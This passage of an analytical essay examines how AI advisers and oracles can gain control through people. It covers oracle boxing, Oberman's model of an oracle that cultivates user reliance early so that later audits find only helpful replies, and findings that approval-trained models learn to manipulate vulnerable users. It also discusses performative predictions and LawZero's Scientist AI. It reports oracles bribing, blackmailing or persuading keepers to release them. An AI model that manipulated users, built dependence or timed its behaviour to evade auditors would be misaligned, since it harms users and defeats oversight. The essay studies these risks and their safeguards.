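Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues, whose work Lavi discusses, tested part of the idea in a related experiment. They asked Brazilians to choose between policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election, then used language models to predict choices the models had not seen. The models did better than simply assuming that each person always prefers the policies of the candidate on their side. That is a weak test for a delegate with a binding vote. The delegates' mistakes also might not cancel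 out across the population, because ten million delegates built on one model could all misread a bill in the same way.

Lavi considers three further dangers. Manipulators could feed delegates false information, digital voting could expose how people voted, and leaders would have to give away their own power to set up the system. Lavi finds the last problem almost paradoxical and answers it with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the idea has a chance, however slight, only if people develop it. This is a reason to do research on delegates, but it assumes that a failed attempt would leave politics no worse off.

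AI delegates preserve one person, one vote, but they abandon human-only action. An AI that reads a bill and casts a vote is an agent, and its owner is what Feng and colleagues call an observer, who watches while the AI does the work. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* adds that politics should form citizens as well as produce decisions, and people who leave every bill to a delegate get little practice as citizens. In a stricter version, the delegate would only recommend a vote and briefly explain why, and the owner would cast it. With hundreds of bills a year, many owners would probably approve most recommendations without reading them.

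## How an adviser that only talks can gain control

A voter might approve her AI delegate's recommendations without reading them. She casts every vote herself, as a strict human-only rule requires, but its recommendations determine how she votes. Critics of tool and oracle AI argue that the same problem arises wherever people act on a system's answers, because the system then acts through them.

People follow doctors and road maps every day without losing control of their lives. The danger comes from an adviser that picks its answers for their effect on the listener. This could arise without anyone intending it, from the search for a plan that works or from training that rewards the listener's approval.

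### What "report the best action" leaves open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky had criticised, replied in 2012. He conceded that an oracle that only proposes plans might turn out to be the best design. But he objected that a short English description of such a machine leaves out most of the program, and that the danger lies in the part left out.

Before Karnofsky's tool can report the best action, it has to work out what the user wants and predict the result of every possible action. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew how to write the code for either step, and each step involves choices that affect what the user does.

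No computer can check every possible action. A treatment plan with twenty steps and ten options at each has 10<sup>20</sup> possible versions, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. It has to take shortcuts, as route planners do. A fast route planner may guarantee only that its route is within a known factor of the shortest, so its method determines which of several good routes the driver sees. A search for cures has no such guarantee. The patient gets the best plan the search happened to find, and whoever designed the search influenced which plans it could find.

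The adviser's explanation is just as selective. If a chess computer tells a player to move a pawn and she asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, biologists can't tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. AlphaFold can now help check this, but then the biologists are relying on a second AI.

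The program also needs a definition of success. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a patient who asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The oracle replies that he can't get rid of it, that he will soon die whatever he does, and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. He believes it and ends his life, which removes the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. An oracle built to give its user accurate beliefs would score perfectly here, though it only answered a question. Under other definitions, a program that maximises the goodness of the result might tell a useful lie, and one that maximises the user's happiness might talk him into taking drugs.

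Yudkowsky didn't say that any of these failures was certain, and part of his case is out of date. Today's language models usually understand what a patient means by getting rid of a disease, and they explain themselves fluently. But these abilities came from training, some of it on human approval, rather than from a program that someone wrote and others could inspect. An engineer who wants to know why a model explains a plan one way rather than another therefore has to ask what the training rewarded.

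### Plans that people won't stop

In *Tools versus agents*, a 2012 forum post, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong considered which plans a superintelligent tool would rank highest. A plan that starts by killing named people one after another would rank low, because people would become suspicious after the second death and stop, so the plan would fail. But ranking plans by whether they would succeed also favours any plan that people won't want to stop until it is too late. It favours plans that keep using the AI too, since a brilliant adviser is useful for almost any goal. People following the list would therefore tend to come back for more advice, even if the AI had no preferences of its own.

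People would judge these plans by their summaries, so Armstrong thought that writing a good summary was nearly the whole problem. If the program selected summaries by whether people would later agree they were good, a plan that altered people's minds until they agreed would pass. People also couldn't easily train the program by choosing the better of two summaries, because they wouldn't know what the plans really were.

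Several commenters replied that the danger depends on what the score measures. If the tool scores each plan by what will happen after people read about it, a persuasive plan can score higher. That advantage disappears if the tool instead scores what would happen if somebody carried out the plan, because the reader's reaction no longer affects the score.

A useful medical adviser has to consider how patients will react. Suppose one course of tablets cures 90 per cent of the patients who finish it, but half give up because of nausea, while another cures 70 per cent and nearly everybody finishes. The first cures 45 per cent of those who start and the second about 70, so the adviser should recommend the second, but it can only work this out by predicting how many patients will finish. The first treatment would also do better if the adviser played down the nausea. A designer can let the program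 predict who will finish while leaving the effect of its wording out of the score, but the designer has to choose to do this, and Karnofsky's two steps don't mention that choice.

### Oracles with a reason to manipulate

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), which Armstrong wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, criticises various ways of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with so narrow a design. The main difficulty is that even if the box is perfect, "the AI can affect the world through its answers" (Armstrong and O'Rourke, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, 2017). The AI could feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its keepers, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle's player surprisingly often persuaded the supervisor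 to release them. Such games are weak evidence about machines, but they show that text alone can make a forewarned person give in.

They assume a worst case in which a superintelligent oracle would earn its highest reward by escaping and could send at least one message that would lead to its escape. They then look for a way to remove the oracle's incentive to send such a message.

A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose a hospital asks how many of its valve patients will have a stroke next year. In one case out of a hundred, chosen at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits a year, compares the answer with the true number and rewards accuracy. In the other ninety-nine, the machine switches the oracle off without a reward before anyone reads the answer. Manipulative text can't earn a reward, because the oracle gets none when people read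 its answer. If the machine uses the squared error as the penalty, the oracle does best by reporting its actual average estimate.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose customers and investors reacted to published forecasts. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 once a forecast of 6 became public. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. The questions must also have answers that people will learn even if they never see the oracle's. If the hospital asks whether a new treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden.

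Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no. It has to be rewarded for each answer separately. If its reward also depended on later questions, the oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. A newer model describes what can happen when an adviser's reward depends on a long series of answers.

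### A model of growing reliance

At first, a driver checks the directions her assistant gives her. They are usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) mathematically models this kind of change. Adam Oberman works at McGill University and LawZero, and is one of Bengio's co-authors on the July paper about Scientist AI.

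In each round the adviser sends a message. With probability ε the person does what the message directs, and with probability 1 − ε she does what she would have done anyway. This ε is her reliance. At 0 she ignores the adviser, and at 1 the adviser is in effect an agent that acts through her. Her reliance then changes before the next round:

ε<sub>next</sub> = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the share of her reliance that fades in each round, and η is how strongly a message builds new reliance. η is high for messages that flatter her or encourage dependence, and can be zero for a plain answer. 1 − ε is the room left for reliance to grow.

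If η = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and a person begins by ignoring the adviser, her reliance after one round is 0.10. In the second round she keeps 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 of it and gains 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090, for a total of 0.185. After ten rounds it is about 0.54. Growth slows because, as reliance rises, there is less left to gain and more to fade. Reliance levels off at η/(η + δ) = 0.67, where the gain and the loss in each round are both 0.033. If the adviser then sent only messages with an η of zero, her reliance would take about 14 rounds to halve.

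The adviser's own messages therefore change how much people rely on it. Earlier work on AI boxing treated the adviser's influence as a fixed property of the box.

### What the person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the best result that person can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. In the simplest case, she chooses each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Without an adviser, she always does the hard task. If her reliance on the adviser is ε, the worst possible adviser recommends the easy task every time, and she can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. With the figures above, that guarantee is 0.46 after ten rounds.

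He proves that, whatever the person values, more reliance never raises this guarantee, because an adviser with more influence can imitate one with less. Suppose one adviser directs 60 per cent of the person's behaviour and another directs 40. The first can send the second's messages two-thirds of the time, which covers 40 per cent of her behaviour, and spend the remaining third telling her to do what she was about to do anyway. The worst the more influential adviser can do is therefore at least as bad as the worst the other can do.

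The proof assumes that for each thing the person might do by herself, the adviser can send a message recommending it. Without this assumption, having influence can make the adviser worse off. For example, if the adviser can only say "take the easy option" but gains when she takes the hard one, it is better off if she ignores it. A language model can recommend nearly anything, so the assumption is reasonable for chatbots.

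Even a little reliance can do a lot of harm when mistakes have lasting effects. Suppose the person discounts each round to 0.9 of the one before, so that an endless series of rounds worth 1 each is worth 10 in total. With a reliance of just 0.05, Oberman's general bound on her loss is 5 of that 10. The bound is this high because one bad step can spoil everything after it, but in many situations she would lose much less.

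However, a lower guarantee doesn't by itself make a person worse off. An adviser that always recommends what she would have chosen does her no harm, though her guarantee is only 1 − ε. Oberman still counts the lost guarantee, because she could not resist if the adviser's behaviour changed. He follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. By that standard, the heart patient loses power when she trusts an excellent surgeon, though she would probably accept that trade. Oberman's overall index of loss does count the good the adviser does. The theorem about guarantees shows only how exposed she is. She comes to harm only if the adviser also sends messages that exploit her reliance against her interests or are wrong.

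### Why the switch comes at sixteen rounds

Oberman next supposes that the oracle is motivated by the approval it earns in each round. A plain answer earns full marks for its content. A message that cultivates reliance is a little less useful and earns *c* fewer marks, but it raises ε. People who rely on the oracle more also question it less and rate the same answer higher, by αε. The oracle therefore loses marks once and gains them in every later round. Oberman compares this to a firm that charges little at first to win customers who will find it hard to leave.

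His main example sets *c* = 0.1, α = 1 and η = 0.01, with no fading. The oracle counts each round at γ = 0.95 of the one before. A cultivating message in the first round costs 0.1 and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the approval in each later round. Without the discount, the oracle would break even after ten more rounds. With it, the return from *n* later rounds is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.95<sup><i>n</i></sup>)

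If the oracle spends one round of a fifteen-round session cultivating, it gains 0.097 over the other fourteen, slightly less than it loses by cultivating. In a sixteen-round session, it gains 0.102 over the other fifteen, which is more than it loses. Its best policy is therefore to answer plainly throughout a fifteen-round session but to cultivate in a sixteen-round one.

The sharp boundary says when a motive appears, not when people lose control. In a session of sixteen rounds, cultivating pays only in the first, and reliance ends at 0.01. Oberman's formulas give these figures for longer sessions:

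| Rounds in the session | Rounds in which the oracle cultivates | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 27 | 0.24 |
| No limit | 64 | 0.47 |

The oracle does all its cultivating at the start, when it has the most rounds left to benefit from it, and then answers plainly. An auditor who sampled conversations from the second half of a long relationship would find only helpful replies.

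The weight the oracle gives to future rounds matters as much as the length of the relationship. If it weighted each round at only 0.90 of the one before, cultivating reliance would gain it 0.09 over all later rounds, less than the 0.1 it would lose, so it would never do so even in an endless relationship. At 0.99, it would continue until reliance reached about 0.90. The same model with the same approval scores can therefore be a plain adviser in one product and a manipulative one in another.

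When reliance fades between rounds, the oracle may never stop cultivating it. Oberman computed one such case with γ = 0.9 and the earlier values η = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. Cultivating reliance is no longer worthwhile for the oracle once reliance reaches about 0.74, but fading holds reliance at 0.67, so the oracle never stops. He has no general proof for the case with fading.

### Capping influence and resetting memory

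Suppose a developer checks the adviser once, before launch, and certifies that users currently ignore it and that no single message can shift their behaviour by more than their current reliance. The second condition always holds, because reliance is defined as the share of behaviour that follows the message. Every later message therefore passes, even as reliance climbs to 0.47 or beyond. Oberman proves that no such certificate can bound the eventual loss if it leaves out how long the relationship lasts and how much the adviser values later rounds.

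A cap on reliance works better if the conversation can't raise it. For example, a hospital could require its doctors to decide one case in five without seeing the AI's recommendation, which would keep their reliance at or below 0.8. In the two-task example, a cap of 0.2 would guarantee the person at least 0.8 in each round, however long the relationship lasted. But an oracle rewarded for approval would still have a reason to increase reliance up to the cap.

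A cap on reliance also can't undo what has already happened. Suppose an adviser recommends an irreversible step, such as signing away a house, in every round. With reliance capped at 0.05, the chance that the person has not taken the step after fifty rounds is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8 per cent. The cap limits the influence of each message, but the adviser can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

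The other safeguard resets the relationship at fixed intervals. If the intervals are short enough, the oracle gives up more by cultivating than it can gain back before the reset, so it has no reason to start. This is why the fifteen-round session is attractive. Resetting doesn't limit how much influence the oracle could build within one session if it cultivated for some other reason, and it doesn't reverse earlier damage.

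In Oberman's model, a reset returns the person's reliance to a starting level. Erasing the assistant's memory may not do this. The driver who has forgotten the way home will follow the directions just as closely tomorrow, even if the assistant has no record of her. Oberman allows for a trusting user whose reliance is still high after the reset, but his result that short sessions remove the motive assumes that reliance returns to zero. To get close to zero, a company would have to keep people away from the assistant for a while or give them practice at deciding alone.

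Nobody can infer a safe session length from the example either, because its numbers are invented. If each cultivating message raised reliance by 0.10 instead of 0.01, cultivating would benefit the adviser in sessions as short as three rounds. Oberman concludes that "the dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence", but a more intelligent adviser would presumably be better at building reliance and need less time to benefit from it. Both safeguards also have drawbacks. A cap limits good influence as well as bad, and an assistant that forgets its user has to ask the heart patient for her history again.

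### Approval, obedience and good advice

The motive in this model depends on a reward for approval, and some evidence suggests that such rewards teach manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest properly, so a test that averaged over all users could easily miss the problem. The experiment did not involve real users, and it did not test whether a model would give up approval now to gain more of it months later.

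Commercial training may be less dangerous than this. Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested one on 3,600 invented conversations in which the final reply could weaken the user's judgement, for instance by settling a question of values that the user had left to the assistant. The preference model did not reliably discourage such replies, but it didn't strongly favour them either, although raw user feedback would suggest that people strongly prefer them. The paper warns that ratings may reflect how satisfied people are at the time and miss long-term effects. A company that trains directly on its users' ratings would have more reason to worry than one that uses a preference model like this.

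Oberman also assumes that people like a cultivating message slightly less than a plain answer. The oracle therefore gains from cultivating only if it is patient, and short sessions help prevent it. If people like flattery as much as plain advice, *c* is zero and the oracle gains from cultivating in any session longer than one round. If they like flattery better, it gains even in a single exchange, and no reset removes the motive. The finding that AI models trained on approval flatter people suggests that people often do prefer flattery, so Oberman's model may overstate how much resets help.

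In another respect, the model is too pessimistic, because it assumes a person either obeys a message or ignores it, while real people also use advice to make their own plans. A driver whose assistant tells her to leave the motorway may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a different exit. Oberman shows that someone who reasons this way can guarantee at least as much as the person in his model. The two are equally well off at a reliance of 0, and equally badly off at 1, when their own plans never take effect. He has not proved that the reasoning person's guarantee falls steadily as reliance rises from 0 to 1. Advice with reasons, such as the tool's list of alternatives and likely effects, could help people stay between these extremes.

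Reliance in Oberman's model also grows only when the adviser cultivates it, however good the advice is. He made this choice so that his guarantees would hold regardless of the advice's quality. But the driver in his own example stopped checking the directions because they were usually right. In the model, people would gradually rely less on an adviser that gave plain, accurate answers, whereas in reality they would probably rely on it more. Oberman therefore separates answering from cultivating too sharply, since the most helpful answer may also build the most reliance.

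The model leaves out two other ways people can lose control. Skills decline with disuse, and neither safeguard restores them. An adviser can also change what people want, which the sociologist Steven Lukes considered a form of power that its subjects may never complain about. Oberman leaves this to future work because he measures loss against the wishes the person had at the start. The model also uses a single number for reliance, although the heart patient might follow an AI closely on flights and hardly at all on surgery. Experiments on how people use advice could test whether their reliance on AI grows anything like this curve.

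### Taking away the reward

Consequence-invariant training would remove the incentive that drives Oberman's oracle. LawZero's predictor would earn no reward for approval, so α in Oberman's terms would be zero. A cultivating message would bring no reward and would reduce the predictor's accuracy, which training penalises. This remedy is better than keeping sessions short because it works however long the relationship lasts and however much people enjoy flattery. But it depends on LawZero's unproven argument that training without such rewards rarely produces hidden goals by accident.

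Bengio and colleagues add that their predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes long strategies harder, but this protects users less than it seems to. In Oberman's model, the effects of earlier messages are stored in the person's habits, so a system without memory could still benefit from reliance it built last month. If a user's question shows that she no longer checks the answers, the predictor can infer that she relies on it, and only its lack of a reward protects her.

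The scaffold, which LawZero wants people to be able to audit, needs the same discipline. A company could train a predictor exactly as Bengio and colleagues require, then test two versions of the scaffold on its customers and keep the one that brings them back more often. That version might open every answer with a compliment or end it with an invitation to ask again. The predictor still wouldn't be rewarded for the outcome, but the company would have reintroduced the reward for reliance through the scaffold, which the training rule doesn't cover. An auditor would have to check why the company chose that version, because a compliment looks harmless.

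The guardrail would struggle to prevent this because it checks each answer separately. If the harm is that a patient can no longer make medical decisions without the AI, each answer might raise the probability of that harm too little to reach the threshold, even though a thousand answers together make it likely. The check before launch has the same weakness. The scaffold could use the predictor to estimate the effect of the whole relationship, such as how likely the patient is to depend on the AI after a year of daily use, and withhold further answers or send her to a doctor when that probability gets too high. Someone would first have to decide how much dependence to allow.

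People would come to rely on good answers even if the predictor were honest and its scaffold well audited. LawZero's safety argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, but a patient can become dependent on a predictor that makes no errors. Once she stops checking its answers, she will follow its honest mistakes too, and so will everyone else who uses it. She will also be following a system that other people own and can replace with a less honest one. By then her guarantee is as low as it would be with Oberman's scheming oracle, because it depends on how closely she follows the advice, not on how she came to trust it.

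## How honest predictions change what people do

An adviser that had no goals, made no mistakes and never encouraged people to rely on it would still affect what happens whenever people acted on its forecasts. Sometimes either of two different forecasts would come true if people read it, so whoever chooses the forecast also chooses the outcome.

Suppose a lender's model rates an applicant as likely to default. The lender charges her more interest, her payments become harder to meet, and she defaults. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which change the outcomes they are about. A performative prediction can also prevent the outcome it forecasts, as when a forecast of burglaries brings police who deter the burglars. A forecast that nobody reads or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality*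 (2026) goes too far in holding that the effect occurs whenever a prediction concerns people.

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's settings, ℓ for its loss, and *D*(θ) for the data the world produces once people use the model. A model with settings θ<sub>S</sub> is performatively stable if

θ<sub>S</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ<sub>S</sub>)

If engineers release a stable model and retrain it on the resulting data, they get the same model back. A single probability *p* is stable when *p* = *f*(*p*), where *f*(*p*) is the chance of the event after people have read the forecast *p*. Mathematicians call such a *p* a fixed point.

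### Two correct forecasts of a bank run

A newspaper asks an AI how likely it is that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank this month. Readers who see a high number withdraw theirs, which makes a run more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a formula for this in which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all be correct. With the lowest moved to 5 per cent, the formula becomes

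*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.05)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

| Forecast in the newspaper | Chance of a run once people have read it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% |

A forecast of a 30 per cent chance of a run would be wrong, but forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent would both be right. A run is eighteen times as likely after the 90 per cent forecast. An AI that only has to tell the truth has no basis for choosing between the two. Publishing both wouldn't help, because readers would have to guess which one other readers believed.

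The newspaper could choose its forecast from experience by printing a number, observing how often runs follow, and printing that frequency next time. Under the formula, a forecast that starts at 50 per cent falls below 6 per cent after ten updates, while one that starts at 70 per cent rises above 88. The first forecast therefore determines whether the bank is safe, even if nobody gave it any thought.

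Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if, among other conditions, small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Otherwise, it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to algorithms that learn from a continuous stream of data, if their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Ordinary learning can therefore produce a self-fulfilling forecast that nobody intended.

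The data won't show that another forecast was possible. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never count against the model. If a newspaper printed a forecast of 90 per cent every month, there would be runs in about nine months out of ten, and its editors would conclude that their forecaster was excellent.

### Why rewarding accuracy makes things worse

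The newspaper might instead reward the AI for being accurate after publication. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0. A correct forecast *p* then has an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 at 5 per cent, 0.24 at 60 per cent and 0.09 at 90 per cent.

Of the three correct forecasts, the AI gets its lowest penalty with 5 per cent, but only because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. If the highest correct forecast had been 97 per cent, its penalty would have been 0.029, and the same reward would have favoured the run. A false forecast can also score better than all the correct ones. If the newspaper prints 0 per cent, the real chance is about 4 per cent, and the penalty is only 0.0405.

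Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 100 per cent. For questions with two possible outcomes, a specially designed score can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, but it still favours either the highest or the lowest of the correct forecasts. For three or more outcomes, no score can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be this close. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. The simulations assumed that the true probabilities respond linearly to forecasts, so the error may be a different size in real markets.

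These results support LawZero's ban on training a predictor with the accuracy of forecasts it has already released.

### A true shortcut that slows everyone down

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, half of them through A and half through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes as many minutes as the number of cars on it divided by 100. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. Every trip therefore takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

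A navigation app now reveals a lane from A to B that takes almost no time. The first driver to use it needs 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others follow, until all 4,000 drive from Start to A to B to End, and each needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Together they lose 1,000 hours every morning compared with before. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's trip longer.

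The app gave correct information throughout. Even at the end, the fastest route uses the lane, because a driver who avoids it needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. She is free to ignore the app, but doing so adds five minutes to her journey, and she can't get back to 65 minutes unless the others give up the lane too.

The result depends on how many people the app tells:

| Drivers who know about the lane | Their journey | Everyone else's journey | Average |
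|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 min | 65 min |
| 500 | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |
| 1,000 | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 2,500 | 65 min | 77.5 min | 69.7 min |
| 4,000 | 80 min | – | 80 min |

With 500 users, the app slightly reduces the average journey time. Once it has more than 2,500 users, they are slower than they were before it existed. But drivers without it are slower still, so no user has a reason to delete it.

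In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) asked which road networks are immune to this, meaning that people who learn about more roads never end up slower. They found that a network is immune only if it consists of sections joined end to end, and within each section every route has a stretch of road that no other route uses. The four-road example fails this condition once it has the lane, because cars can drive the lane in either direction, and no route then has a road to itself. Few real networks meet it, but this doesn't mean that apps slow traffic in most cities. The theorem shows only that some combination of travel times would produce the paradox in a network that fails the condition.

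Simulations suggest that in real cities, too, the effect of route advice depends on how many drivers follow it. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) combined GPS data with routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. As more drivers used a service, its recommended routes concentrated on fewer roads. In light traffic the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions, but in heavy traffic the benefit weakened, disappeared or reversed as adoption grew. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) modelled the San Francisco Bay Area with every driver following continuously updated routes. Of the 440 kilometres of road congested in the morning peak, 110 were local roads where the rerouting had created new congestion.

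David Metz, of University College London, finds emerging evidence that digital navigation increases the use of minor roads, but says very little data is available. The clearest test comes from Google, which owns the best-known navigation app. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) report in *The power of collaboration* that for six months, in ten large American cities, Google Maps alternated daily between its normal routing and a modified version. The modified version steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments per city, onto routes that took about as long.

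Google changed the recommended route for fewer than 2 per cent of trips. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the road segments it had chosen, and by about 0.35 per cent across all the roads that gained or lost traffic. These benefits are small, but drivers who didn't use the app shared them. The results also show that an adviser can shift a city's traffic by changing a small share of its recommendations. Google also decided what counted as an improvement, and drivers given an altered route would probably not have noticed, since it took about as long as the usual one.

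### Forecasting a world without the forecast

The counterfactual oracle designed by Armstrong and O'Rourke gets a reward only when a machine hides its answer from everyone, so it predicts the chance of a run if nobody reads a forecast. That chance is a single number, say 8 per cent, so the oracle doesn't have to choose between 5 and 90 per cent. If the newspaper prints 8 per cent, the chance falls to about 6, which makes the forecast slightly too high.

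A counterfactual oracle's forecast can be far from the actual result. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a fictional company would have earned 6 without a public forecast, but it earned 7.8 after the oracle publicly forecast 6. They had set the profit at 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The only forecast that would have come true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An investor who wants to know the actual profit needs that number, but it is correct only because publishing it adds 4.5 to the profit. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence the profit, though even its forecast of 6 raised it by 1.8.

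For some purposes, the right forecast is one of what would happen if nobody were warned. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of future risks should turn into self-negating prophecies. A hospital that learns that 40 of its valve patients will have strokes if nothing changes can try to prevent those strokes, which would make the forecast wrong. But the forecast is less useful for deciding how many beds the stroke ward needs, because that depends on how many strokes happen after the hospital has acted.

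The design also sometimes leaves people without an answer. When the machine hides one, the hospital must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which doctors read the second one's answer. The 2021 design avoids this gap by hiding answers only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning, so users see every real answer. But that leaves no real cases of hidden answers for checking the system's predictions of what would have happened without its answer.

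### Letting code choose among correct forecasts

Bengio and colleagues take the opposite approach and require LawZero's predictor, Q, to account for publication. They treat each released answer as an intervention, an action that can change the future but not the past. The scaffold can therefore ask Q how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed 5 per cent, or 30, or 90. It looks for a forecast *q* that satisfies

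*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(Q̃(*y* | *x*) = *q*))

Here *y* is the run, *x* is the information the scaffold gives Q about the situation, Q̃ is the released answer, and "do" means someone sets that answer deliberately. This is the condition *p* = *f*(*p*) again, with Q estimating *f*. For the bank, the scaffold would find 5, 60 and 90 per cent. It then has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people have audited. Choosing the lowest predicted harm, for example, would select 5 per cent.

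Sometimes no forecast satisfies the condition, and the scaffold may then release the one that comes closest, which can do harm. Suppose a hospital postpones any valve operation if the forecast risk of serious complications is 20 per cent or more. The patient's risk is 30 per cent if surgeons operate now and 5 per cent if they first treat an infection. Any forecast below 20 per cent is too low, because the surgeons would operate now, and any forecast of 20 per cent or more is too high, because they would wait. The closest whole-number forecast is 19 per cent, which is wrong by 11 points, while 20 per cent is wrong by 15. The scaffold would therefore release 19 per cent, and the surgeons would operate at a risk of 30 per cent.

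The guardrail wouldn't stop this, because it compares releasing the answer with giving no answer, and in this example the surgeons would operate either way. A scaffold that put the lowest harm first would release the 20 per cent forecast because it protects the patient, even though it is false. Bengio and colleagues accept both closeness and lower harm as criteria, so somebody has to decide which comes first.

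Two conditional forecasts would serve the patient better than any single number: 30 per cent if surgeons operate now, and 5 per cent if they wait. Both are true whatever the hospital decides, and Q is meant to answer questions of this kind. They solve the patient's problem because one hospital makes the decision. A depositor can't use them in the same way, because her risk depends on what thousands of others do after reading the same newspaper.

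### Does ignoring its own influence make the predictor less accurate?

In the forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, Lorxus objected that LawZero's system would predict as though its words had no effect, or as though it didn't exist. People want predictions in order to act on them, so a system that ignores those actions describes a slightly different world from the one they live in. Lorxus added that the system would leave out the electricity and chips it uses and the work of the scientists who build it.

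The complaint about unheard words applies well to the counterfactual oracle, because more training didn't fix the errors in its published forecasts. An oracle's predictions can also change what people do even if the oracle ignores that effect. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) warns that an oracle without situational awareness, or knowledge of its own place in the world, could produce a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

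The 2026 version of Scientist AI largely avoids the objection, because Q has to predict what follows from its own released answers. In practice, though, Q can't learn from the effects of its releases until a later training run includes them as ordinary records, so at first it has to infer how readers will react from how they reacted to other forecasters. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, deliberately created cases of performative prediction to the training data. Readers may react differently to a famous AI than to a toy example, and nobody has tested how well what Q learns from these cases would apply to its real releases.

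Later records may not help much in checking Q's estimates. If the scaffold always prints 5 per cent, nobody will observe what a forecast of 90 per cent would have done, so Q's estimate for 90 per cent goes unchecked.

Lorxus also doubted that there is a unique correct probability when the probability affects the outcome. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the data and the prior fix a single probability once somebody specifies which forecast people will read. But they concede that several forecasts, or none, may be consistent with their own effects, and they leave the choice to the scaffold. Lorxus was therefore right that honesty alone doesn't determine what to publish.

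### Who decides whether there is a run

| How the forecast comes about | What decides between 5 and 90 per cent |
|---|---|
| A reward for accuracy after publication | The model, which favours the more predictable outcome |
| Repeated retraining | The starting point |
| A counterfactual oracle | Neither is on offer; the oracle reports the chance in a world without a forecast, and people decide whether to publish it |
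| LawZero's scaffold | Code, following criteria that people wrote |

The counterfactual oracle leaves most of the power with the people who ask the question and publish the answer. The newspaper's editors can't choose the number, but they decide when to print it, knowing that it will affect what depositors do.

In LawZero's design, the model's estimates determine which forecasts are available, so a mistake in Q can still put the wrong forecast in the newspaper. The code only applies the rule it contains, so most of the power belongs to the people who wrote the criteria and defined the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that people should define harm because it is a question of values, and they don't claim to have answered it. An auditor can at least read a written rule and object to it, which nobody can do with a preference hidden in a model's weights.

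The written rule may have to limit what people learn. In the traffic example, no honest announcement of the lane gets everyone to work in 65 minutes, because once all the drivers know about it, each does best by using it. A guardrail that counted lost time as harm would require keeping the lane secret. Whoever wrote that definition of harm would save each driver 15 minutes by withholding a fact that any driver would want to know.

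## Who controls the adviser and who uses it

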